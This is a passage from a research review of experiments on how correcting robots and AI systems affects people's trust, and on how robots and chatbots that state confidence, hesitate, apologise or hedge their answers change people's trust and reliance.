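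The timing results don't depend on these labels. People stepped in earlier with the competent robot, when more of its path remained. But the tests treat about 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate the certainty of the results.

They also measured how far the robot's movement had pointed away from the correct hole by the time people stepped in. This divergence was smaller for the competent robot (0.0047 against 0.0075 with legible motion), which they interpret as less tolerance of error. However, needless corrections have a low divergence because the robot was on course. If people made more of them to the competent robot, this would explain some of the difference.

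### What legible motion did not do

Legible motion did not significantly change how often people failed to make needed corrections or made unnecessary ones, and it did not clearly lead them to step in earlier. The experiment had only ten people per combination, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

In every group, people who used more force over the course of a correction tended to place the shape slightly more precisely. For the incompetent robot, this relationship was significantly weaker when its motion was legible than when it was predictable. Wang and colleagues conclude that a robot shouldn't always assume that a forceful correction is precise.

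Legible motion shows where a robot is going but not how sure it is, so an arm that heads clearly for the wrong hole looks confident. Participants also only had to watch the arm, and they caught most of its failures whichever way it moved. At home, disclosure might help mainly by telling a busy owner which two of twenty dishes to watch, and an experiment in which people watch all 64 placements can't show that benefit.

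People may also respond to a robot's record by changing the kind of feedback they give. Chi and Malle (2023) found in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* that teachers chose between telling a robot what to do and evaluating what it had done. Their choices depended on its recent performance, its overall progress and their emerging trust in it. So trust can influence how people teach, even if it doesn't determine how often they step in.

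### Correcting a face detector

Researchers can test how correcting a machine affects trust by showing two groups the same machine and letting only one group correct it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, did this online with 153 people. Their system supposedly found human faces in photographs, but the researchers had prepared its answers by hand.

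All participants reviewed three rounds of 30 images. In 18 of the 90 images, the system drew a box around something other than a face or missed a face. One group corrected these errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections, and they added a 45-second pause after each round, supposedly so the system could update. The other group only marked each image as right or wrong and believed that the answers would go to the researchers.

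Honeycutt and colleagues also varied how the system's accuracy changed over time. It rose from 70 to 80 to 90 per cent for some people, stayed at 80 for others, and fell from 90 to 70 for others. They expected the effect of correcting to depend on this, because earlier research on human teams had found that people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their input and less if the leader ignored it. By that reasoning, people who corrected an improving system would trust it more than people who only watched it improve.

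Averaged over all three patterns of accuracy, the group that made corrections reported less trust in the system and gave lower estimates of its accuracy. The effects were small, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust and 3.5 per cent of the variation in the error of people's estimates. Whether the system improved had no significant effect on trust.

People noticed the improvement. Those who saw accuracy rise rated the system as having improved much more than did those who saw accuracy stay constant or fall. Among people who made corrections, those who saw accuracy rise were also more convinced that the system had used their corrections properly than were those who saw it stay constant. Even so, their trust did not recover significantly.

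Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors makes them more memorable. A glance is enough to approve an image the machine got right, but a wrong one takes work, so people spend more time on the errors and may remember them better. Annoyance at the extra work could have the same effect.

The trust score was the average agreement with three statements: that the system performs reliably, that its answers are as good as a highly competent person's, and that it is easy to follow what it does. The first two are close to judgements of accuracy, so it isn't surprising that trust and estimated accuracy fell together. The score is also weak evidence of whether people would use the system. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could correct its errors. An owner might therefore think less of a robot after correcting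 it but be more willing to keep using it.

### A second experiment without a clear loss of trust

Unlike the other group, the people who made corrections worked on the errors and believed that the system was learning. Either difference could have lowered their trust. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated the two. Some of the 107 people in their first experiment redrew the boxes, and others only marked images as right or wrong. Within each of these groups, some believed that the system would update between rounds and others did not. The system's accuracy was always 80 per cent.

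The abstract reports that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. The tests in the paper do not support this for the new experiment:

| Outcome | Effect of redrawing boxes | Effect of believing that the system updated |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score | Not significant | Not significant |
| Estimated accuracy | Lower, but narrowly missed significance | Not significant |
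| Perceived change over the three rounds | More negative, barely significant | Not significant |

The experiment also could not show what happens when a system improves, because the accuracy of the system it used never changed. The claim in the abstract fits the 2020 results, and Honeycutt and colleagues discuss the two studies together as if both had found a loss of trust.

The lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that correcting leaves trust unchanged. Even if the true effect were as large as the one found in 2020, an experiment with 107 people would miss it about a third of the time. The two studies also aren't independent, because Honeycutt and colleagues reused their earlier data for two of the four groups (the people who redrew boxes and believed in the updates, and the people who did neither). The evidence that correcting a face detector lowers trust therefore comes mainly from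 one experiment.

Everyone's estimates of the system's accuracy fell significantly between the first and third rounds, although it made just as many errors in each. This included people who only marked errors, so repeatedly seeing obvious errors may be enough to lower people's opinion of a machine, even if they don't have to fix them.

### Correcting where opinions can differ

Honeycutt and colleagues then ran a second experiment, with 144 people and a different task. Software sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and listed the five words that had most influenced each decision. The program was real, but the researchers had tampered with it so that it associated "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" with history. It was right about 80 per cent of the time.

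One group gave the system no feedback. A second group corrected its decisions and rated how relevant its five words were. A third group did both and also replaced the words with its own list. Both groups that gave feedback believed the system was learning from them, though it never changed. A third experiment repeated this with 94 computer science students and varied the order of the passages.

Giving feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy in either experiment. In both, people in all groups thought the system became more accurate over the three rounds, the opposite of what happened with the faces.

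Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much room each task leaves for opinion. A box drawn on a photograph either marks a face or it doesn't, so someone who corrects a wrong box is fixing the machine's error. But sensible people can disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history, so someone who changes the list may feel that they are bringing the system closer to their own way of thinking. They may also come to agree with some of the system's choices, which would explain why it seemed to improve when it had not.

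This is plausible, but the experiments did not isolate subjectivity. Every passage came from one of two subjects, so the classification had a right answer, and only the choice of words was open to opinion. The text system also explained its decisions and the face detector did not, so the explanations could have made the difference. Because the face experiment in the same paper found no significant loss of trust, the paper does not establish that the tasks differ in their effect on trust. They differed more clearly in how people thought accuracy had changed.

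A household robot might drop a bowl, or it might put a mug in the cupboard when its owner prefers the hook. If Honeycutt and colleagues are right, correcting the second mistake should do less damage to the owner's opinion of the robot, because the robot has misjudged a preference rather than failed at its job.

### Teachers who credit and blame themselves

Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, found that active teaching can protect trust. They randomly assigned people to teach or supervise a virtual robot that was learning how to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They controlled the robot's performance so that it went from making many mistakes to almost none over 15 trials. Participants reported their trust throughout the training.

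The teachers' trust held up better than the supervisors' when the robot made early mistakes. The teachers also came to trust the robot more on additional tasks and took more credit for its improvement. These differences appeared even when the robot learned slowly.

The teachers gave themselves credit for the robot's performance, which may have helped them see early mistakes as a stage in learning rather than a sign of a bad robot. This belief was largely mistaken, because the researchers determined how the robot performed. Trusting a robot because you think you taught it well could be a mistake if it learned something else or nothing at all. In Chi and Malle's study, the robot ended up nearly flawless, so high trust was reasonable by the end.

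A robot that keeps performing badly can instead reduce people's trust. In *The Effects of a Robot's Performance on Human Teachers* (Hedlund, Johnson and Gombolay, 2021), people taught a robot by demonstration. According to Wang and colleagues, an incompetent robot lowered people's trust both in the robot and in their own ability to teach. They also cite a study by DelPreto and colleagues in which a less accurate robot seemed less trustworthy and less intelligent, and increased people's workload.

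People who blame themselves for a robot's failures may give up on good lessons. The robot might be failing because it lacks an ability no lesson can supply, such as telling glass from clear plastic. If it said so, its owner would have less reason to feel like a bad teacher. This benefit of disclosure would be separate from any gain in teaching or trust. Hedlund and colleagues' finding shows that the self-doubt exists, but not that disclosure would relieve it.

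### More involvement without more trust

If teaching a robot builds trust because people feel responsible for the result, more involvement should produce more trust. Tarakli (2025), in *Teachable Robots for Education*, tested this with 143 adults and NAO, a small humanoid robot that learned to tell circles, squares and triangles apart. One group taught the robot by saying whether each choice was right. A second group watched an experimenter teach it, a third only heard that it had been trained, and a control group heard nothing about its training. The robot really learned from the feedback, usually mastering the task in about 15 choices.

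The participants then rated the robot on seven-point scales:

| | Taught the robot | Watched the teaching | Heard about the training | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of having invested in the robot | 3.10 | 2.06 | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| Feeling that the robot was "theirs" | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Trust in its competence and reliability | 4.06 | 3.95 | 4.02 | 4.24 |
| Emotional trust | 4.44 | 4.39 | 4.11 | 4.57 |

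Teaching made people feel that they had put more of themselves into the robot, but it did not make them feel that the robot was theirs or increase either kind of trust. The control group had the highest trust scores, though the difference was not significant. An experiment of this size could detect medium effects but might miss small ones.

Across all participants, those who felt more ownership trusted the robot more. Differences in ownership accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in trust in its competence and 6 per cent of the variation in emotional trust. This does not show that ownership causes trust, because a general liking for robots could raise both ownership and trust. People who were more inclined to see human qualities in machines also trusted the robot more. Since teaching did not increase ownership, the experiment could not test whether greater ownership would lead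 to greater trust.

Tarakli suggests that the teachers had too little choice to feel that the robot was theirs. They could only tell it which shape was correct, and the correct shape had nothing to do with their own goals or preferences. An owner who decides where the glass bowl goes has more say, and so might feel differently about the robot.

After these ratings, everyone played a card game in which they used two rules to work out the shape and colour of hidden cards. The robot then gave its own answer, and people could change theirs. The researchers had secretly given the robot a different rule for colours, so some of its colour answers were wrong. People who had taught the robot were not significantly more confident in its answers than anyone else. All groups were more confident in its shape answers than in its colour answers, with averages of 5.3 to 5.9 for shape and 3.9 to 4.4 for colour.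 Their confidence seems to have depended on how well the robot was doing in each part of the game.

Trust scores poorly predicted what people did. The two kinds of trust together explained only 5 per cent of the variation in how often people adopted the robot's shape answers, and they did not significantly predict whether people adopted its colour answers. Patton and Wickens found the same gap between trust and reliance in their review. Even if correcting a robot changes an owner's trust score, it may hardly change which of the robot's answers the owner accepts.

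### Why the results differ

The experiments compare rather different things:

| Study | Comparison | Did the machine visibly improve? | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | Redrawing boxes or only marking errors | For a third of the conditions | Lower |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, faces | Redrawing boxes or only marking errors | No | No significant effect |
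| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, textbooks | Correcting the system or giving no feedback | No | No significant effect |
| Chi and Malle, 2024 | Teaching or supervising | Yes | Higher |
| Tarakli, 2025 | Teaching, watching, hearing about training or none of these | Yes, for those who taught or watched | No significant effect |

Visible improvement alone can't explain why Chi and Malle's teachers trusted their robot more than the supervisors did, because the supervisors trained the same kind of improving robot. For improvement to explain the contrast between these teachers and the people who corrected the face detector, teaching would have to make people respond more strongly to it. The 2020 face experiment tested for this combined effect and did not find it, although only about 26 people corrected the improving system. Tarakli's teachers also saw their robot improve, and they trusted it no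 more than people who had not seen it improve.

The amount of improvement could still affect trust. The face detector made errors in 10 per cent of images even in its best round, while Chi and Malle's robot became nearly flawless. Teachers may forgive early mistakes only once the mistakes stop. Tarakli measured trust only after the training, so the experiment could not show whether teachers' trust fell and then recovered.

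The distinction between objective and subjective tasks only partly fits the results. Chi and Malle found a gain in trust when the task was appropriate behaviour in a healthcare setting, which is more a matter of judgement than the position of a face. But Tarakli found no loss of trust when the task was telling a circle from a square, which is as objective as finding a face, so correcting a machine on an objective task does not reliably reduce trust.

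Attention to errors is the most promising explanation. In the 2020 experiment, correcting meant extra work only when the system was wrong. Tarakli's teachers gave the same brief response whether the robot was right or wrong, so its errors took no more effort than its successes, and their trust did not suffer. The textbook task fits too, since people rated the words for every passage, including those the system had classified correctly. Equal attention to errors and successes would remove a penalty to trust, but it would not explain why Chi and Malle's teachers were more trusting than supervisors. The credit that teachers gave themselves could account for that difference.

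This explanation still rests on comparisons between experiments that differ in many other ways. The one significant loss of trust was small, and it did not recur in the 2026 experiment, where it should have. An owner's trust in a household robot probably depends much more on how well the robot works than on whether the owner has corrected it.

None of these machines flagged doubtful answers. The face detector drew wrong boxes the same way as right ones, and people had to find and fix the errors themselves. If a robot asks "Hook or cupboard?" before it puts the mug away, its owner can give it the same information as a correction would, without having to undo anything. If the attention account is right, answering the question should reduce the owner's trust less than moving the mug afterwards, provided the robot doesn't ask so often that its questions become as memorable as its mistakes.

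## Experiments on trust in robots that state their confidence or admit mistakes

A robot putting away a mug can admit its doubt before it acts by asking "Hook or cupboard?" It could instead hesitate on its way to the cupboard, or apologise after putting the mug in the wrong place. Researchers have tested each of these behaviours, but mostly with robots that advised people or did jobs for them, not robots that learned from them. The results therefore concern how disclosure affects trust and reliance, and provide little evidence about correction or learning.

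### Stating confidence before a decision

*Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 61 students at a US military school worked with a simulated scout robot. In each of eight missions, the robot scanned 15 buildings and reported whether each was safe. The student then decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Students lost three minutes if they entered a dangerous building without the gear. Putting it on and taking it off took 40 seconds, so wearing it in every building would have used up the ten minutes allowed for the mission. The students therefore had good reason to consider the robot's reports. The robot was wrong about three buildings in every mission.

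Every student worked with eight versions of the robot, a different one on each mission, which covered all combinations of three features. Half gave only a verdict, such as "I think the place is safe", and the other half added a confidence level, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment." Half acknowledged each error afterwards and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. Half looked like a dog and half like a machine on wheels.

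| | No confidence stated | Confidence stated |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (7 = highest) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Reports that students followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Feeling of understanding the robot's decisions (7 = highest) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Correctly named the robot's faulty part | 41% | 28% |

The students trusted the robot far more when it told them how sure it was, even though this meant admitting doubt. The gap was just as large after the first mission (5.00 against 2.91), before anyone could compare versions. After that mission, students trusted the robot that looked like a dog less than the one on wheels, but this difference soon disappeared.

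### Higher trust and better-placed trust

The students trusted the robot more when it stated its confidence, but they followed it less. Someone who obeyed every report would have made the correct decision 80 per cent of the time. The students did worse than that without confidence figures and better with them.

The averages also show roughly where the students went wrong. A decision was incorrect if the student followed a wrong report or rejected a right one. Without confidence figures, 31 per cent of decisions were incorrect. But 20 per cent of reports were wrong and the students rejected 10.7 per cent of reports, so the two kinds of mistake could add up to 30.7 per cent at most. Allowing for rounding, the students must have followed practically every wrong report, and nearly all the reports they rejected must have been right. The robot's errors were apparently missed dangers, so its wrong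 reports were all-clears, and a student in a hurry would be more likely to ignore a warning than an all-clear.

With confidence figures, let x be the percentage of decisions in which students followed a wrong report, and y the percentage in which they rejected a right one. Then

x + y = 14.9

(20 − x) + y = 21.1

which gives x = 6.9 and y = 8.0. The students followed about a third of the wrong reports and rejected a tenth of the right ones. (This assumes that putting on the gear needlessly counted as a mistake. If it didn't, they followed more of the wrong reports.)

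Wang and colleagues point out that the students followed 78.9 per cent of reports, close to the 80 per cent that were correct. Better evidence is that the reports they rejected were the incorrect ones, because a student who rejected three reports at random would also follow 80 per cent of them but would be correct only 68 per cent of the time.

They could do this because the robot's confidence was informative. The robot sometimes reached the wrong conclusion when its faulty sensor disagreed with the others, and its stated confidence was lower in those cases. No version of the robot gave uninformative figures, so the experiment can't show whether students valued the admission of doubt or the better decisions that came from it. Wang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, at least for the robot that gave no figures. They think students trusted it less because they had over-relied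 on it and suffered the consequences. If so, a robot whose stated confidence is as unreliable as that of some language models probably wouldn't gain as much trust.

Students who saw confidence figures felt they understood the robot better, but they were less likely to name the part that needed repair (last two rows of the table). Wang and colleagues suggest that these students let the figures guide them, while students without figures had to work out for themselves what was wrong. The owner of a kitchen robot might likewise check the mug whenever the robot reports 55 per cent confidence, but not know what to teach it because they never find out that it confuses the blue mug with a blue bowl.

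The promise to learn had no significant overall effect on trust, compliance or decisions. It seemed to raise trust slightly when the robot gave no confidence figures (from 2.86 to 3.13) but not when it did (5.09 and 5.05), though this difference narrowly missed significance. The students worked with each robot for only one mission, so they never saw it keep its promise. A household robot that put the mug in the right place the next day might gain more trust.

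### A hedge that was not to blame

Designers may worry that a phrase such as "I think" makes a robot sound weak. In *Is It My looks?*, every version of the robot used the phrase, so the phrase cannot explain the differences in trust. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) tested this more directly. A robot called HERB disagreed with people about how to do a shared task and told them, "I think I know the best way of doing the task." This lowered their trust. The experimenters suspected that "I think" was the cause, so they had another 52 people work with a robot that said, "I know the best way of doing the task."

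Trust was about the same. Several people said they did not believe the robot, and one commented that "the robot was wrong, which made me not trust it." The comparison reused data from the original experiment, so participants were not newly assigned at random. But it suggests that people objected to the claim itself and that stating it more firmly did not help.

### Earlier work on confidence displays and explanations

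Most experiments measure trust once, at the end of a task. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, measured it while people shared control of a robot. When the robot became unreliable early on, people lost trust, but ratings collected after the run did not show this. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot's performance. An experiment that measures trust only at the end could therefore miss the moment when an admission of doubt raised or lowered it.

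Desai and colleagues also had the robot give feedback about its confidence. This changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust in it. This supports the idea that disclosure can change what people do without first changing their trust in the robot. For example, a driver who sees the robot's confidence drop can take the controls for a difficult corner without trusting the robot any less.

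The same group argued in *Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013) that trust in shared control should rise and fall with the robot's performance, which limits both over-trust and under-trust. According to a project summary on the research-funding site Grantome, feedback on the robot's status could improve operators' trust, although it increased their workload. The project also found that operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation. Designers could therefore raise trust by keeping operators uninformed, which is a good reason not to aim for high trust alone.

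The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes a 2019 experiment by Wright and colleagues, in which people's confidence in a robot fell after it made a mistake, even when it was open about its reasoning. This is consistent with the scout robot result because the two robots disclosed different things. The Army uses "transparency" to mean conveying intentions, reasoning and plans, and a robot can explain a bad plan without expressing any doubt about it. The scout robot gave no reasons but indicated which reports to question.

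### Hesitating during a task

The puzzle-piece videos showed that people can read a robot's confidence from its speed when they are watching for it. People may also judge a robot's ability from how it moves. Bector and colleagues describe recent work in which a robot arm moved hesitantly, with drawn-out timing and retreating movements. Observers associated these movements with lower competence and a lower chance of success.

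When a robot is unsure, its signal should lower people's estimate of its chance of success. A side effect is that people also think the robot is less competent in general, which could be unfair if it hesitates over two dishes and handles eighteen well. Attaching the signal to a single decision may limit this effect. *Expressing a robot's confidence with motion-based artificial subtle expressions* (2013) proposed a robot that turns slowly towards a person before giving low-confidence advice, so the hesitation applies only to that advice.

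A long pause can also look like a breakdown. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the bin. Before each video, people bet two dollars of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss and stated how confident they were in the bet. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The first video showed a success, a failure, or a failure followed at once by a success. The table gives the average change in score after that video:

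| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded straight away | – | +1.31 |

Freezing hurt people's confidence in the robot when it then gave up. When it went on to finish the job, their confidence rose about as much as if it had never stopped. Violette and colleagues found no significant differences among the videos that ended in success. The differences among the videos that ended in failure are uncertain, because they narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests. The results for the successful videos are still encouraging for a kitchen robot that pauses over the mug and then puts it in the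 right place. The robot gave no reason for its pause, and saying "I'm not sure where this goes" might have made even an unfinished attempt look less like a fault.

The wrong choices are more worrying than the physical failures in a robot that learns from people. They reduced people's confidence less, and 42 per cent of those who saw the flask go into the bin thought the robot had succeeded. An owner could easily correct such a mistake by naming the right object, but only after noticing it. When a robot moves smoothly, people may credit its skill and fail to correct its misunderstanding.

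### Apologising after an error

A robot that didn't know it was wrong can admit the mistake only afterwards. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* followed 30 people's trust through successes, failures and apologies. A robot dog with an arm fetched foam bricks for a small wall and, in a separate task, counted the bricks left in storage. It showed a glad face after a success. After a failure it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 100:

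| | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 65.3 | 65.2 |
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

After the apologies, participants regained 44 and 38 per cent of the trust they had lost. Trust fell by about 20 points after each failure, and rose by 9 to 11 after each success and by about 8 after each apology. The apologies themselves may have had a smaller effect, because every participant received one after each failure, leaving no comparison group to show how much trust would have returned without it.

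After the apology for the missing brick, ratings of how friendly, supportive and communicative the robot seemed returned to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Despite the apologies, people's willingness to give the robot another try fell sharply after the second failure.

Cameron, de Saille and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, included the missing comparison group. They showed 326 people a video of a robot guiding someone through a building. The robot left the lift on the wrong floor, realised its mistake and eventually reached the right room. In one version it said nothing about the mistake, in another it apologised, in a third it explained how it could tell it was on the wrong floor, and in a fourth it both apologised and explained.

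| | Without → with apology | Without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Liking (5 = highest) | 3.38 → 3.67 | Not significant |
| Capability (5 = highest) | 3.81 → 3.56 | 3.60 → 3.78 |
| Trust in its performance (7 = highest) | 5.30 → 4.96 | Not significant |
| Intention to use it (7 = highest) | 4.24 → 4.57 | Not significant |

People liked the robot more when it apologised, but thought it less capable and trusted its performance less. They were still more willing to use it. Cameron and colleagues had predicted this split from research that separates warmth from competence in how people judge each other. They cite a 2014 experiment by Kaniarasu and Steinfeld in which an apology had the same two effects. The explanation made the robot seem more capable and less deceitful.

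All these effects were small, and the participants only watched a video. But the results show that whether an admission lowers trust can depend on what the questionnaire measures. An apology will raise the robot's ratings if the questions are about liking and lower them if they are about ability. The apology may have lowered ratings of ability by drawing attention to an error that viewers would otherwise have overlooked, much as fixing errors by hand may make them more memorable.

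An explanation also helps people correct a robot that learns from them. If the robot says "I put the mug in the cupboard because that's where the other cups go", its owner can tell which rule it has got wrong, which they couldn't do if it only said "Sorry about the mug".

A robot may not need to apologise or explain itself after a failure if it soon does better. Violette and colleagues' robot did neither, yet after watching it succeed in two videos, 95 per cent of people bet on it with at least moderate confidence. Those who had first seen it fail remained slightly less confident than the rest, but they had also seen one fewer success.

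### When a robot has an expressive manner

A robot's general manner can also reduce the effect of an error on trust. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), people worked with an expressive robot that made an error, an unexpressive one that made an error, and an unexpressive one that worked reliably. Fifteen people said they would give the job to the expressive robot, while six chose the reliable one. People trusted the expressive robot significantly more than the unexpressive one that erred, and not significantly less than the reliable one.

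*Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022) similarly reports that faulty behaviour significantly lowered trust in a silent robot but not in one that spoke. However, the two robots were tested in separate experiments, and a significant result in only one does not show that speech made the difference.

An expressive robot may lose more influence when it makes mistakes. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, had 50 men talk and make decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half of them, and stayed still with the others but said the same things. The first two sessions went smoothly, but in the third Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its suggestions illogically. According to Drexel University's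 *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the robot's influence on people's choices then fell by more than half.

When the expressive robot erred, activity rose in brain regions that people use to interpret others' intentions. The researchers concluded that people treated the errors as social offences. Higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually linked to bonding, were associated with lower trust and less influence. These patterns did not appear with the motionless robot, whose errors people seemed to treat as technical faults.

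Topoglu and colleagues conclude that expressiveness can make errors disproportionately damaging to trust, but their evidence is mostly indirect. In Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues' *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026), four of the researchers write that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. The errors were also designed to be rude, so people could be expected to respond to them socially. They might not react the same way to a robot dropping a bowl. Ayaz and colleagues have yet to test whether acknowledging an error or apologising would repair the damage.

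A friendly manner can even lead people to trust a robot that doesn't deserve it. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students took turns with a robot dog to search for cubes that held the key to a code. The dog was either good or bad at finding useful cubes, and either attentive or aloof. The attentive dog followed the student around, hopped when the student found a useful cube and lowered its head when the cube was useless.

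The dog then recommended answers to nine visual puzzles, and five of its answers were wrong. Students who had worked with the bad but attentive dog trusted its abilities about as much as those who had worked with a good one, and they followed about as many of its wrong answers. Only the dog that was both bad and aloof lost much trust. One student trusted the attentive dog "not because it's always right", but because it felt like something to count on. This seems to conflict with the findings about Pepper, but the dog's mistakes were failures to find things, and its manner was not offensive. People may forgive an attentive robot for incompetence but not for rudeness, though nobody has compared the two kinds of error directly.

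Manor and colleagues told all the students that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes, so the effect of this warning is unknown, but students still followed wrong answers after hearing it. The warning applied equally to all nine puzzles, whereas the scout robot's confidence figures helped people identify which reports were likely to be wrong. Similarly, a kitchen robot that says "I'm still learning" every morning gives its owner no more reason to check the mug than the plates.

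## Experiments with chatbots that hedge or ask questions

Researchers can test the effect of admitting doubt more precisely with a chatbot than with a robot, because they can add a few words to an answer and change nothing else. They can also plant errors and count how many people accept them. Their experiments mainly examine how much people rely on the chatbots. The chatbots gave advice or followed instructions, and none learned from the participants.

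### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. Participants could consult any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources, and half of these answers were wrong. The answers contained no hedges for 104 people. For 92, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for 94, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The other 114 saw no AI answers.

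| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (5 = highest) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (5 = highest) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (5 = highest) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

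First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and significantly increased accuracy. (*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* mistakenly describes this experiment as finding no gain in accuracy.) Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects in the same direction. The two wordings did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a chatbot should say "I".

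The effect on trust depended on how trust was measured. People who saw first-person hedges thought the system was about as trustworthy as the other groups did, but were less willing to use it.

People without the AI did slightly better than any other group. They based 93 per cent of their answers on their own internet searches, compared with 19 per cent among people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. Relying on a system that was wrong half the time lowered people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but most of that loss disappeared when the system hedged in the first person.

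### Rejecting wrong answers or rejecting all answers

Lower acceptance helps people only if it falls further for wrong answers than for right ones. Kim and colleagues' exploratory figures allow this comparison:

| | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 11.5% | 67.0% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 7.8% | 56.4% | 43.6% |
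| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 10.8% | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 5.2% | 67.2% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 16.9% | 52.0% | 48.0% |

An impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of right answers by 12 points and of wrong answers by 15, so it mostly made people more doubtful of any answer, right or wrong. A first-person hedge lowered acceptance of right answers by 3 points and of wrong answers by 8.

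The first-person group also accepted fewer of the unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge (56 against 67 per cent), without rejecting more right answers. That difference accounts for much of the first-person wording's apparent advantage. Seeing "I'm not sure" half the time may have made the group check the other half more carefully. The figures come from only eight questions, and Kim and colleagues report no significance tests for them.

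Kim and colleagues attached the hedges to right and wrong answers equally often, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to look for other evidence, which could reveal the errors. In the first-person group, people drew on their own internet searches for 34 per cent of hedged answers and 23 per cent of the others.

The wording also affected how people explained the doubt. About 21 per cent of the first-person group attributed it to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7 per cent of the impersonal group, who more often thought the question was hard or the evidence conflicting. The difference could matter more for a robot learner than for a search engine. An owner who hears "I don't know where this goes" learns that the robot lacks information the owner could supply, whereas "It's unclear where this goes" could mean that nobody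 has decided.

### Displays that reduce checking

If hedges work by prompting people to check, a display of uncertainty that discourages checking should not help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three displays and found that one discouraged checking. The study gave 192 people eight medical questions and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw a percentage for the whole answer, a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on each word according to how unsure the model was when choosing it.

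None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate. With shaded words, people agreed with the AI significantly more often. They accepted 89 per cent of right answers and 57 per cent of wrong ones, compared with 83 and 52 per cent without a display. With a percentage for each reasoning step, acceptance hardly changed, but people opened the AI's links for 32 per cent of answers, compared with 56 per cent without a display. They also searched the web less.

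Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. But people's judgements did not improve, so they may have mistaken a detailed display for a check of the answer. The model's figures were also often overconfident. The displays differed in design as well as detail. For example, the steps appeared in an interactive diagram, while the figure for the whole answer appeared as a simple bar. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of design.

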